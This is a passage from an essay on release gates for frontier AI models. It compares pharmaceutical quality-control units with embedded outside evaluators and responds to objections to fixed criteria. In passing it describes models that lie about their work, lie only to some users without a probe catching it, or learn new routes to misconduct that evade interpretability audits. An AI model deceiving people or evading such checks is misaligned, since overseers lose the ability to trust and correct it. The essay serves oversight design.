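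If the investigation had found no cause, the protocol would allow one larger test, fixed in advance, with 1,500 new questions and a limit of 39 flags. A sound model that failed the small test by bad luck would usually pass the larger one. The company would report both results but could not average them or run a third test.

If the product manager still wanted staff to have the rejected model, the board committee could override the gate. The company would then have to explain in the public record why it had given its engineers a model that it knew lied about its work.

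### Who can say no

US drug rules give this job to a quality control unit. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), gives the unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, materials in production and finished drugs, including those another company makes under contract. The unit reviews production records to make sure any errors have been fully investigated. It also approves or rejects procedures and specifications that affect the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, so a production team can't loosen a criterion on its own. The unit must have adequate laboratory facilities, and the company must write down the unit's responsibilities and follow them.

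The unit's staff have formal authority, backed by a separate rule that finished drugs failing their specifications must be rejected. But they work for the manufacturer and have an interest in its success, and the regulation does not describe the unit as independent.

Embedded evaluators have nearly the opposite strengths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Six METR employees have since begun work at Anthropic.

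| | Drug maker's quality unit | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal regulation | Voluntary commitment by Anthropic |
| Employer | The manufacturer | METR, a nonprofit |
| Access | Production records and laboratories | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Announced role | Approve or reject products, materials and procedures | Check, report and publish |
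| Control over publication | Not covered by the rule | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories |

The terms have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let the reviewers see only the internal report and gave Anthropic a veto over publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing. Under the newer terms, Anthropic lost the veto but used its right to redact much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but readers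 have to take much of the argument on trust.

Even so, the access exposed a disagreement about one of Anthropic's own thresholds. In a November 2026 review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

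A criterion should specify in advance how to treat uncertainty. With a limit of 2, a central estimate of 1.97 passes if the limit applies to that estimate, but fails if the limit applies to the top of the plausible range and that range extends above 2. For a warning threshold, the top of the range is the better choice, since the purpose is to act before the danger is certain.

Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the company and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A partner on that scale seems unlikely to be fully independent. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled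 way to fund this work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. It plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support evaluators.

The protocol would use both an internal quality unit and embedded evaluators, and each would make the other harder to ignore. The quality unit would have the power to stop a model, because the company is responsible for what it builds. The evaluators would hold the lodged protocol, watch the investigation and publish any override.

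### Objections to fixed gates

**Criteria go out of date.** *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that fast technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that most AI risk standards date from before frontier models. A criterion written for one generation could easily be meaningless for the next. The protocol therefore expires after each model, and a company could write new criteria as often as it liked, provided it did so before it had results to protect. If a model developed an unexpected ability halfway through a run, there would still be no criterion for it. The quality unit should then be free to stop the run on other grounds, since the lack of a criterion is no reason to continue.

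**Companies will aim to get certified.** *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes that private auditors, certifiers, insurers and customers use interpretability as evidence. Permanent logs would trace a model's decisions to its internal circuits, and certifiers would run standard interventions to confirm that those circuits worked the same way from version to version. Insurers could base premiums on how robust the safety-critical circuits were.

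The proposal rightly emphasizes tests that others can repeat, but a circuit can stay the same while the model learns a second route to the same misconduct. Sengupta and colleagues themselves warn of "explanation theater", compelling stories about a model that collapse under scrutiny, which they say could give auditors false confidence. They also concede that the field lacks standard benchmarks and that some of its main tools don't yet scale to frontier models. In response, they propose designing models to be easier to inspect, even if that means giving up some capability.

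For now, certifying laboratories makes more sense than certifying models. An outside body could send several laboratories the same model organisms, some flawed and some sound, and certify the laboratories that classify them correctly. A company could still train a model narrowly to pass its own gate, so the protocol holds some instruments in reserve and uses new questions each time.

**Gates delay the companies that use them.** The invented investigation took 11 days before any retraining, and a careful company would also face false alarms. A rival without a gate could get ahead in that time. Companies can shorten the delay by building model organisms and qualifying instruments while a model trains, but they can't remove it. Anthropic has already accepted a longer delay. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors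 or evaluators, but that pledge falls well short of a shared gate. Until rivals accept similar rules, commercial pressure will probably lead to requests for overrides, which is the strongest practical argument for publishing them.

Rules can replace judgement if a manager sees that three criteria are met and stops asking whether the model is safe. Barrett and colleagues have a related worry that safety documents can look coherent even when nobody who signs them understands the system. This risk grows when companies work quickly and AI writes part of the documentation.

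Their remedy is to assess the decision maker as well as the documents. The decision maker would make a written case that they understand the decision, the system in its setting, the safety argument and how the question has been framed. They would have to show that they can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise each of these. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

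At the staff-use gate, an examiner might ask the head of the quality unit what the probe would show if the model lied only to free users. Someone who understood the probe would answer that it might show nothing. The examiner could then ask which evidence in the safety case would reveal those lies, and an honest answer might be enough to delay the model even though it had met every criterion.

In the robot company exercise, trying to spell out this understanding led the researchers to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They have not yet tested whether their questions measure real understanding, and an articulate executive might do well on them without having any. The assessment would therefore add to the gate's protection but couldn't replace a numerical limit, and a model that exceeded the limit would still fail the gate however well the person in charge could explain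 why it should continue.
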